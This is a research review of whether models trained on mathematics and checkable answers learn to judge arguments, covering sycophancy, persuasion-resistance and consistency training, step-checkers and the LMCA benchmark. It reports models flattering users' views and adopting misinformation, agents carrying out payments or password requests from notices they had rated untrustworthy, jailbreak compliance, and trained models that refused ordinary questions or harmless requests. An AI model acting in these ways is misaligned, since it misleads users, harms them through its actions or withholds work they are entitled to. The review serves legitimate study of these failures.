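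Training on chat with the reward model also scored higher than training on checked mathematics in several further tests. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the Arena-Hard scores were 85.1 for chat and 69.0 for mathematics. Adjusting for length and formatting barely changed the gap for the smaller model. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the two in the same order but gave much lower scores, 40.5 for chat and 32.8 for mathematics instead of 79.4 and 64.2, so the gap was about half as large. Gemini did not score the base model, so the gain from mathematics under that judge is unknown.

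Both judges report which response they prefer, not whether its argument is sound. Suppose a user asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. One model gives a confident, well-organised answer that changes the meaning of "harm" halfway through, and another gives a less polished answer that uses the word consistently. A judge that misses the change will probably prefer the first. The chat model also has an advantage on such tests because it was trained to score well on a model of human preferences, and the tests measure preferences again. The limit on what training with checked answers achieves might therefore be a limit on how often judges prefer the model's responses, and the mathematics model could be just as good as the chat model at finding flaws in arguments.

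Testing Yin and colleagues' models on arguments that experts have rated could help settle this. If the ratings from the model trained on checked mathematics matched the experts' more closely than the base model's did, and about as closely as the chat model's, then its lower chat scores would mostly reflect style. If only the chat model improved on the base model, training on checked answers would be missing something that matters for judging arguments. The Llama models would be the better test because they could follow the instructions before training, so a gain would be harder to attribute to learning how to answer.

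## Experiments on training models to resist and detect misleading arguments

Several teams have tried more direct ways than mathematics practice to train a model to judge arguments well, such as rewarding it for keeping a correct answer under pressure or for spotting a bad step in reasoning. Most then tested their models on questions with an answer key, though one of the earliest experiments did not.

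### From facts to opinions

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models, which are now long out of date. The models often repeated a user's opinion, and the larger ones did so more. The rate of agreement rose by about 20 percentage points from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 from 62 billion to 540 billion. Agreement was therefore not a sign of low ability. The models rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 when it was presented alone, but tended to accept it once a supposed professor of mathematics had endorsed it.

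To reduce this tendency, Wei and colleagues created claims with known answers, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt included a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true. The model learned to give the right answer whatever the professor thought.

The team then tested the models on survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, again after a user had given an opinion. These questions have no answer key, but sycophancy can be measured without one. When the user gave no opinion, the models didn't particularly favor the answers the user would have liked, so any extra agreement must come from sycophancy. After training, the four models matched the user's view between 4.7 and 10 percentage points less often. These figures pool the three subjects, so the effect on philosophy alone could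 be larger or smaller.

A disposition to disregard the user's opinion transferred from verifiable questions to unverifiable ones. To pass, a model only had to ignore a sentence about what the user thought, without assessing any philosophical argument. A model that picked its answers at random would also have passed.

Wei and colleagues also relied on known answers to filter the training data, removing every claim that a model got wrong when the prompt included nobody's opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, it has no way to predict when the right answer will agree with the professor, and it may learn to guess. On false sums, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without this filter and almost perfectly when trained with it, although the training contained no mathematics. The smallest model, which probably couldn't judge enough of the claims correctly,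 came to accept every false sum. A developer could not apply the same filter to moral claims, because nobody can mark the model's answers right or wrong.

### Firmness without judgement

A model that must judge arguments should sometimes change its mind. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared training that teaches only resistance with training that teaches both resistance and acceptance. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with each sometimes trying to persuade the other by logic, emotion or a claim to credibility. At each turn they generated several possible replies and followed the conversation onwards from each. The score of a reply was

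s(reply) = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the sum of s over the replies that follow it.

A reply that says only "I disagree" can therefore earn a high score if it leads to correct answers later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. They trained one version only on cases where it should stand firm, another only on cases where it should give way, and a third on an equal mix.

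Before training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation in 61% of attempts to persuade it. Training it only to resist persuasion cut this to 15%, and balanced training cut it to 23%. But the resist-only model's accuracy on ordinary trivia questions fell from 73% to 44%, because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. The balanced model's accuracy stayed at 73%, even after a user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The same reply reduced the untrained model's accuracy to 40%.

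Another test had equal numbers of false challenges to right answers and true corrections of wrong ones. The last column of the table gives a rough d′, calculated from the published averages by counting the challenges as bad arguments and the corrections as good ones.

| Model and training | Kept the right answer when challenged | Accepted a true correction | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 25% | 66% | −0.3 |
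| Mistral-7B, resist only | 65% | 22% | −0.4 |
| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53% | 59% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 55% | 62% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist only | 51% | 14% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80% | 69% | 1.3 |

I left out d′ for the resist-only Llama because a refusal counts as a failure in both columns. Like the players of *Bad News*, the resist-only Mistral rejected far more of what it was told but was no better at identifying what to reject. Balanced training made both models better at telling false challenges from true corrections.

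Some of the effect of balanced training on trivia carried over to commonsense questions, which also had an answer key. Llama-3.1-70B discussed these questions with a weaker model. Before the training, the pair's average accuracy was 78.5% when the weaker model spoke first but only 73.2% when Llama-3.1-70B did. After the training, it was about 78% in either order.

Other studies have measured only resistance. In Huang, Kwak and An (2026), *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, a persuader argued for the wrong answer over four rounds of conversation. The questions were about general facts, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. The researchers trained each of six models on 400 conversations in which it had been persuaded and tested it on 100 others from the same mix. They also tried instructing the untrained models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments.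 The table shows how often the models kept their correct answers when the persuader argued against them.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 25% | 12% |

An instruction teaches a model no facts or logic, so GPT-4o-mini must already have had most of what it needed to resist persuasion. It mainly lacked the disposition to do so. The Llama models, by contrast, hardly benefited from practising on their own failures. But since the persuader always argued for a wrong answer, a model that never changed its answer would have scored 100%. The questions about hateful posts come closest to requiring a value judgement, but Huang and colleagues scored even those answers against existing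 labels.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between subjects more directly in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They borrowed the idea of inoculation from psychology and mixed fact-checked false claims, each paired with a correction, into a model's training data. When these claims were all about health, the model later rejected 84% of new false claims about health, 69% of those about science and 62% of those about politics. The study's four models without this training rejected between 42% and 51% of false claims from a mixture of subjects, so some resistance seems to have transferred from health to the other subjects.

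However, Raza and colleagues measured rejection only on false claims, so the model may have become more suspicious of all claims, including true ones. There is some reason to suspect this. When false claims rose from 10% to 20% of the training mixture, Mistral-7B rejected slightly more false claims, but its accuracy on a test of truthfulness did not improve and its score on a general knowledge test fell by about two points.

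The team hopes models will learn signs of misinformation, such as the phrase "some experts believe". These signs would be as unreliable in ethics as the emotional appeals that Davidson's detectors might flag, because in philosophy "some philosophers believe" is often an accurate report.

### Ignoring a hint and answering an argument

A developer can also use *consistency training* to teach a model to resist pressure without knowing any right answers. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 a question in neutral terms and recorded its reasoning. They then added a remark in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to reproduce its original reasoning despite the remark.

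They tested the model on new questions, with the kind of hint used in training and with eight other sources of bias. For most of these, the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained for just as long on its own neutral answers, without any hints.

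| Source of bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (practised) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square next to one option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Outcome of a bet, when judging whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
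| Wrong answer the model seems to have given already | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Training the model on one kind of hint helped it resist most other kinds, even ones as different as a black square, but helped much less against an argument for the wrong answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that most of the hints draw the model towards a particular option, whereas an argument leads it to copy flawed steps into its own reasoning.

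This is some of the best available evidence for separating disposition from skill. A model can resist a hint by ignoring it, but it has to find the flaw in a misleading argument, because it shouldn't ignore an argument that might be right. The training gave it practice at ignoring things but not at finding flaws. The results roughly fit this distinction, although the effect of a misleading argument still fell by 18% compared with the control, not far from the 22% for the model's own supposed answer or the 24% for the outcome of a bet.

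Because consistency training needs no answer key, a developer could apply it directly to questions about population ethics, without relying on transfer. This would help if an advisor's moral views shift with the user's. But the training pulls a model towards the answer it would give to a neutral prompt. If that answer just repeats educated opinion, as judge D's would, the training makes the model repeat educated opinion more reliably.

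*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also tried a variant that trains the model's internal activity, so that after reading a hint the model processes the question much as it would have without one. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. The sycophancy tests used new questions but the same kind of hint as the training, so they add no evidence of transfer to other kinds of bias.

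An early check in the study supports the view that sycophancy is mostly a matter of disposition. The researchers recorded a small model's internal activity on questions without a hint, then substituted it for the model's activity on the same questions with a hint. The share of cases in which the model avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%, which indicates that the model already had what it needed to answer and that the hint was interfering.

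Irpan and colleagues also trained models against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Their tests included some kinds of jailbreak that the models had not been trained on. On one set of attacks, Gemini's rate of compliance fell from 68% to 3%, but Gemini also became noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The researchers warn that consistency training could teach a model to ignore too much. This matters for a model that judges arguments, because some context is evidence, such as whether the person reporting a drug trial's results works for the manufacturer.

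### Judging a message and acting on it

A model can also recognise that a message is untrustworthy and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, which either requested something, such as a payment or password, or announced a change of schedule. Each model rated a notice's credibility, and then a user asked it to act on the notice using simulated tools. Depending on the model, it carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices it had rated untrustworthy.

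Asking for the rating still reduced harmful actions, which became 15 percentage points more common on average when the researchers left it out. But when Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their own answers, the models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, so prompting a model to reflect is evidently not a reliable defence.

Kanaan and colleagues measured discrimination and response bias separately when they tested warnings and examples of misleading text, and their results resemble those for the inoculation games. The examples lowered one Llama model's trust in everything by about 0.3 standard deviations and left its discrimination almost unchanged. An unrelated message had much the same effect. In this part of the study, however, the models were supposed to tell generated stories from official information, and when annotators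 checked 150 of the stories, they judged 114 true and none verifiably false.

Training worked better than warnings. The team trained two models to refuse 249 generated false notices and to act on 249 genuine ones. It then tested them on 204 real attacks, drawn from scam text messages and fact-checked claims, and on 203 genuine requests. The table shows how often each model acted when it had to rate the message first.

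| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, genuine | Gemma-2-9B, attacks | Gemma-2-9B, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 98% | 87% | 98% |
| Genuine notices only | 97% | 99.5% | 99% | 99% |
| False and genuine notices | 27% | 97% | 16% | 84% |

If each failure to act counts as a rejection, Llama's d′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 and Gemma's from 0.8 to 2.0. After practising on artificial attacks, these models were better at distinguishing real attacks from genuine requests, not just more suspicious. The models trained only on genuine notices learned to act on nearly everything, much as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only models learned to reject nearly everything. A model apparently needs to train on both misleading and genuine examples to learn the difference.

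Without the credibility question, the trained Llama still acted on 71% of attacks, and the result varied so much between training runs that the improvement could be due to chance. The training and the test also used the same set of tools. Whether a payment notice is genuine can be verified, as can a claim about vaccines, so this result doesn't show that the skill transfers to unverifiable problems.

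### Checking each step

A judge of arguments could check the reasoning one step at a time, as developers already train models to do in mathematics. A *process reward model*, or step-checker, scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1 for correctness. In one common method, another model writes 16 solutions to a problem. Each solution gets the score of its weakest step, the scores of solutions that reach the same answer are added up, and the answer with the highest total is chosen.

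Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested whether step-checkers trained on mathematics work in other subjects. They used about 150 multiple-choice questions per subject and compared the weighted vote with a simple majority vote among the same solutions. The results below are for the checker that did best in mathematics.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain from the step-checker, in points |
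|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 2.0 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | 0.7 |
| Law | 35.9% | 0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 0.34 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.2 |

The gain in philosophy amounts to about half a question. Accuracy there was low, so a lack of mistakes to catch doesn't explain the small gain. The checker helped most in subjects that involve calculation, which fits the theory of identical elements. Another checker, trained on mathematics with automatically generated labels, gained 1.3 points in law and lost 0.1 in philosophy.

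The poor result in law may mainly reflect a lack of legal knowledge, as with the small model that Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics. Ethical arguments often depend less on specialised knowledge, so a checker trained on mathematics might do better with them than with law. We can't tell from the philosophy questions, because they were multiple-choice with accepted answers.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a checker on questions from 14 subjects, and it did better than a majority vote in all of them, including by 7.9 points in law. The variety of subjects itself seems to have helped. A checker trained on a random sample of all subjects was better, even for mathematics, than one trained on an equal number of mathematics questions from the new collection.

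To extend this to ethics, a developer would need ethical arguments with each step marked right or wrong. Zeng and colleagues got their labels from a larger model, which read each solution along with the correct answer and looked for the first bad step. In a small manual check, the researchers agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was free of errors. When they withheld both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. Because they removed both at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the answer, which a model labelling ethical arguments wouldn't have.

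The definitions would also need to change. The labelling model's instructions were to mark a step as bad if it was hard to verify. This rule is sensible for a chemistry problem, but a moral argument nearly always rests on at least one premise that nobody can look up, such as that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. A checker that learned this rule could reject almost every argument in ethics at such a premise, including the good arguments.

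### Detecting arguments or detecting topics

A program may have to find an argument in a longer text before assessing it. Researchers have trained models to pick out the sentences that contain arguments in essays, debates and scientific papers. This is much easier than judging whether the arguments are good, and the skill should transfer well across topics, since an argument for studying harder can have the same structure as one for using less plastic.

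In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained four small language models on each of 17 such datasets and tested them on all the others. They scored the models by F1, averaged over the two kinds of sentence. F1 combines the share of arguments a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing earns about 0.5 here. When models were tested on the dataset they had trained on, the best scores averaged 0.79. On other datasets, 97% of the scores were lower than that and 62% were below 0.65.

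The researchers then deleted words such as "because", "should" and "against", along with the punctuation. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily", and a reader can no longer tell whether this is an argument. Yet for three of the four models, average scores across all pairs of datasets changed by no more than 0.02. The models had evidently relied largely on the sentences' topics. If most arguments in a dataset concern the death penalty, a model can do well by detecting words about executions.

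The fourth model had earlier training designed to teach it the structure of arguments across topics. It did somewhat better on unfamiliar datasets, and deleting the words hurt it more, as it should. Training on 16 datasets also improved performance on the seventeenth. But the datasets define an argument in different ways, so some of the failures reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the data. All four models are also far smaller and older than the ones developers now use as judges. The experiment is best read as a warning that a detector can score well on the dataset it trained on while having learned hardly anything about arguments.

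### What is true and what sounds true

A model trained to judge factual claims can learn a shortcut, which is to approve whatever sounds true. It will usually be right, because on most questions the answer that sounds true is true.

Suppose a training set contains 100 arguments, half for true claims and half for false ones. Judge E looks for flaws in each argument, while judge F ignores the argument and judges only by whether the conclusion sounds true. One argument concludes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and another that the Renaissance began in Japan. If all 100 claims are this obviously true or false, and E makes no mistakes, both judges get every verdict right, so the reward can't favour E over F, just as it couldn't favour judge C over judge D.

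The developer can separate the two by adding true claims that sound false and false claims that sound true. For example, it is true that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, but it sounds false. If a share m of the claims are like this, F's accuracy is 1 − m. But finding flaws is difficult, and a judge that is still learning to do it will make mistakes, so E might be right only 85% of the time.

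| Share of misleading-sounding claims | Accuracy of E | Accuracy of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% |

E earns more reward than the shortcut only when more than 15% of the claims are misleading in this way. With fewer, training favours the shortcut, even though the set contains examples where it fails. Wei and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by making the professor's opinion unrelated to the truth, so agreeing with the professor did no better than guessing.

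Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested for this shortcut in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. They showed a model labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, then asked it about surprising truths and common misconceptions. They repeated the test on copies saved at different stages of the model's initial training. The models switched back and forth between favoring what sounds true and what is true, sometimes abruptly, rather than progressing steadily from the first to the second. Meanwhile, their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

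The switching also affected the results of later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to two saved copies of one model, one that had done well on their tests of this kind and one that had done badly. The first then scored 36.3% on a graduate-level science test and the second 29.8%, although the second had had more initial training. How much transfers from mathematics may therefore depend on habits that a model already has and that ordinary benchmarks don't detect.

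This experiment used examples in a prompt instead of training a judge, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced models also show signs of the shortcut. The researchers could predict when one of these models would give up its answer for another 96% of the time, using only the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. Once they had taken these probabilities into account, neither how confident each side sounded nor whether the new answer was correct made a significant difference. In effect, the model had learned to switch whenever it rated the other answer as more plausible.

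That is a good policy for trivia, because a model trained on a lot of text usually rates the right answer as more plausible. In ethics, the same policy would make the model behave much like judge D, resisting both good and bad arguments for unpopular views. This could happen even if the training worked perfectly on questions with an answer key.

Adding surprising truths to the training set should weaken the habit on factual questions. To do the same for ethics, a developer would need a list of moral claims that sound right but are wrong, and Dai pointed out that we have no such list.

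### Planting the flaw

All the experiments in which training clearly made models better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones, and not just firmer, tested them on questions with correct answers. Wei and colleagues used questions without correct answers, but measured only whether the model followed the user. None of these teams trained a judge on arguments about checkable questions and then measured whether it was better at finding flaws in arguments about uncheckable ones. They also didn't train a judge on debates with known answers and test it on contested ones.

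An experimenter can test whether a judge detects flaws in ethical arguments without knowing whether their conclusions are true, by inserting the flaws deliberately. Zeng and colleagues had a model rewrite correct reasoning steps to introduce a contradiction, an irrelevant statement, a false fact, an unjustified assumption or a misreading of the question. Training on the nearly 74,000 errors this produced did not noticeably improve their step-checker, but the same technique could supply a test. The experimenter would take a good argument from population ethics, make a copy in which "better" changes its meaning halfway through, and see whether the judge rejects the copy more often than the original.

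If practice on vaccines raised a judge's d′ on these pairs, but practice at merely ignoring hints did not, that would be evidence that the skill had transferred. The experimenter would also need to make harmless edits to other copies, since a judge might otherwise learn to recognise altered text. The test would cover only the kinds of flaws that people know how to plant, so a judge could catch every change of meaning and still accept a bad moral premise that nobody has thought to question.

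## Tests of language models on questions without an answer key

Researchers can also have a model grade real philosophical and strategic arguments, rather than ones with planted flaws, and compare its grades with experts' grades. If models that practised on mathematics and code agree with the experts more than other models do, the skill may have transferred, though these models usually differ from the others in many other ways too.

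### Grading critiques

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset that pairs position texts, such as a short case for a voting system, with critiques. Cooper and colleagues collected some positions from books, blogs, magazines and coursework, wrote some themselves, and had models write others. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques, about half written by models. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

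Experts grade each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. *Centrality* measures how much the position would be weakened if the claims the critique attacks were false, and *strength* measures how fully the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X lowers the probability of Z by a third, to 50%. It therefore has a strength of 1 but a centrality of about a third.

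Four other scales measure what share of the critique's claims are correct, how clear it is, how much of it is padding, and whether it sticks to one issue. A final scale gives an overall grade, which experts set by multiplying strength by centrality and then adjusting for qualities such as insight and clarity.

Appeals to authority don't count toward a critique's strength. For example, a critique of dualism (the view that mind and matter are distinct) that points out that most philosophers reject it gets a strength of 0 unless it also explains why they are right. Judge D should do badly on critiques like this because it approves whatever fits educated opinion when there is no answer key.

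To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compare its overall grades for two critiques of the same position. Let rᵢ and rⱼ be the expert's grades, with rᵢ the higher. The model's loss is

0 if it also grades i higher, (rᵢ − rⱼ)/2 if it grades them equally, and rᵢ − rⱼ if it grades j higher.

They average this over the pairs for each position and then over all positions. Only the order of the model's grades matters, so a model can't improve its score by grading everything more harshly. Random guessing had a loss of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 comparison, had a loss of 0.080. Since random guessing gets half of the comparisons wrong, GPT-5 got about 23% wrong, weighting each comparison by the gap between the expert's two grades.

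Such a score is reliable only to the extent that the experts agree. In one check, four to six people independently graded 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Averaged over the scales, each person's first grades differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, while GPT-5's grades differed by 0.17. This comparison slightly favors the people, because their own revised grades are part of the average. Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text and disappeared after discussion.

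One remaining example was about the position that we are unfree only when other people actively constrain us. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. According to the critique, it would be strange to call only the second person unfree to walk. The raters' overall grades for the critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. They all agreed that it attacked a central claim, but they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Expert ratings are weakest as a substitute for an answer key in judging how compelling an argument is, which is also where a key would be most useful.

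### An objection that sounds right

One LMCA position is an argument meant to bridge the *is/ought gap*, the supposed impossibility of deriving what someone ought to do from purely descriptive premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

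One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall grades of 0, 0 and 0.05. It is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could hold that belief even if Bertie had no obligation to anyone. A better critique is that the "ought" comes from the second premise. If all her beliefs are true, then whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The experts graded this critique between 0.95 and 1.

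Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique 0.9. Its written reasoning included the fact that the premise describes a belief, which was enough to reject the objection. But the reasoning then treated the belief's content as an "ought" hidden in the premise and labelled this a well-known fallacy. The model seems to have matched the argument to a familiar kind of mistake without fully checking whether the argument made it.

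This was among the model's largest errors, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models several graded examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. This suggests that part of the problem is a disposition to answer without much thought, because the examples can't have taught the models much philosophy.

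### Better models and longer thinking

In the 2025 comparison, more capable models were generally better at judging critiques. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, which did better than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude 3 Opus. Cooper and colleagues had thought the order might differ, since developers might train their best models harder to please users or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better than o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length. Their losses were 0.103 and 0.122, a difference that could be due to chance.

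If practice in mathematics and code had taught these models to reason about philosophy, we might expect them to judge better with *extended thinking*, the long reasoning they practised writing before they answer. The table compares models with and without it, and lower losses are better. In the first six rows the researchers changed only a setting, while in the last four they compared two separately trained versions.

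| Model | Loss without extended thinking | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
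| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Extended thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was 0.001. Given the variation between pairs, the true average change could plausibly lie anywhere between a decline of 0.005 and an improvement of 0.007.

Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. If they are right, the results in the table would be direct evidence against transfer, but several other explanations fit the results about as well.

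The simplest explanation is that the models without extended thinking were reasoning too. Every model's prompt included an instruction to think step by step, so each wrote out some reasoning before giving a grade. The table therefore shows how much extended thinking adds to ordinary written reasoning, which could be very little even if reasoning is essential.

The first six pairs also can't show the effect of the training, because both members of each pair had the same training. If practice in mathematics lowered a model's loss from 0.13 to 0.10 both with and without extended thinking, there would be no difference between the two settings, even though the practice had improved the model's judgement.

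A model also can't learn which standard the graders used by thinking longer. When a position is ambiguous, for instance, LMCA's raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. The prompt in this experiment explained the overall grade but left out that rule, so a model that preferred the most natural reading would be marked wrong on some pairs however long it thought.

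Reasoning had a clearer benefit in a later experiment. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning before grading critiques reduced Opus 4.8's loss by 23%, from 0.065 to 0.050. For the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, reasoning reduced the loss by only 8%, from 0.108 to 0.100.

This doesn't contradict the 2025 results, because the later experiment made a different comparison, between reasoning and giving an immediate grade. The researchers could calculate Qwen's immediate grade from the probabilities it assigned to each digit. They didn't have access to these probabilities for Opus 4.8, so they turned off extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. The score with reasoning came from three attempts. The evaluation was small, and the gap for Opus 4.8 is approximate.

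Even so, the result is good evidence that written reasoning can help at least a strong model judge conceptual arguments. It doesn't show how Opus 4.8 learned this reasoning, which could have come from practice on mathematics, the arguments in its original training text, or human feedback on its answers.

Testing models like Yin and colleagues' on LMCA, with and without reasoning, would help show how much practice on mathematics contributes. Researchers already use LMCA to compare models before and after other kinds of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to avoid risky gambles and used LMCA as one of their checks for side effects.

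### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other benchmarks to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and is scored there by the correlation with the experts' grades, multiplied by 100, instead of by the ranking loss.

Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, the set of consistency checks on a model's probabilities and preferences. It contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, all written by models, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

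The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. They concern situations where someone has accurately predicted the model's behaviour or where the model deals with copies of itself. These questions have correct answers, so they test reasoning about a philosophical subject but not performance on questions without an answer key. The index excludes a separate part of DTBench that measures which approach to such decisions a model favours.

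With LMCA's ceiling of about 85 and a possible 100 on each of the other two benchmarks, the estimated ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, 73.6. Claude Fable 5 had already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in LMCA and ACCoRD. Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA scores to start approaching their ceiling in about a year.

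This is bad news for the view that models trained largely on checkable tasks will stay poor at judging philosophical arguments. But it is weak evidence that practice on those tasks caused the improvement. Developers also made models larger, gave them more and better text, and collected more human feedback. Suppose that the amount of money and skill a developer puts into a model has a correlation of 0.9 with its mathematics score and also 0.9 with its score on conceptual arguments. Even if mathematical practice had no effect on conceptual reasoning, the two scores could then have a correlation of

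0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

People can use a correlation like that to choose between existing models, as Shulman's plan does, without knowing its cause, but they would need to know the cause to decide whether to add more mathematics training.

Rankings on the index also differ somewhat from the general rankings. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. A developer who relied on scores from checkable tasks would therefore have picked a weaker model for conceptual work, though perhaps only slightly weaker.

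Anthropic collaborated on the index and made the top-scoring model, so tests by other organisations are especially useful. In September 2026 Anthropic published findings from METR, an independent evaluator that had tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The model generally did better than publicly available models on METR's tasks. It was especially impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it could measure its progress after every change. But it was below expert level on LMCA and on a task that required open-ended research and a written report.

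METR concluded that the model, like other leading models, is strongest where objective feedback is abundant. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on tasks much like the speed-up task. The gap between the model's results on that task and on LMCA may therefore reflect how much more models gain from near transfer than from far transfer, but we can't tell from METR's test whether far transfer contributed to the LMCA score at all.

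### Training a judge on experts' grades

To get a better judge of conceptual arguments, a developer could train a model on the experts' grades instead of on checkable questions. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this with Qwen 3.6-27B and a few hundred critiques.

The model gives its grade as a single digit, without any reasoning. If p(k) is the probability it assigns to the digit k, its grade is the average

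0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9).

The training rewards the model for spreading its probability in a bell curve around the expert's grade, so the penalty grows with the distance from that grade. If the training only pushed this average towards the expert's grade, the model could match a middling grade by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which would mean that the critique is either worthless or superb.

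The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and training improved the judge's test results every time. The trained judge closed about half of the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, which reasoned before grading, and often did about as well as Sonnet 4.5. The researchers stopped training early, and in one of the five splits, training longer reduced the loss from 0.076 to 0.053. The untrained model's loss was 0.111.

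Most of the improvement came from critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless and graded 0.1 or lower. On one test set, the original model gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques in this group and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a grade that high.

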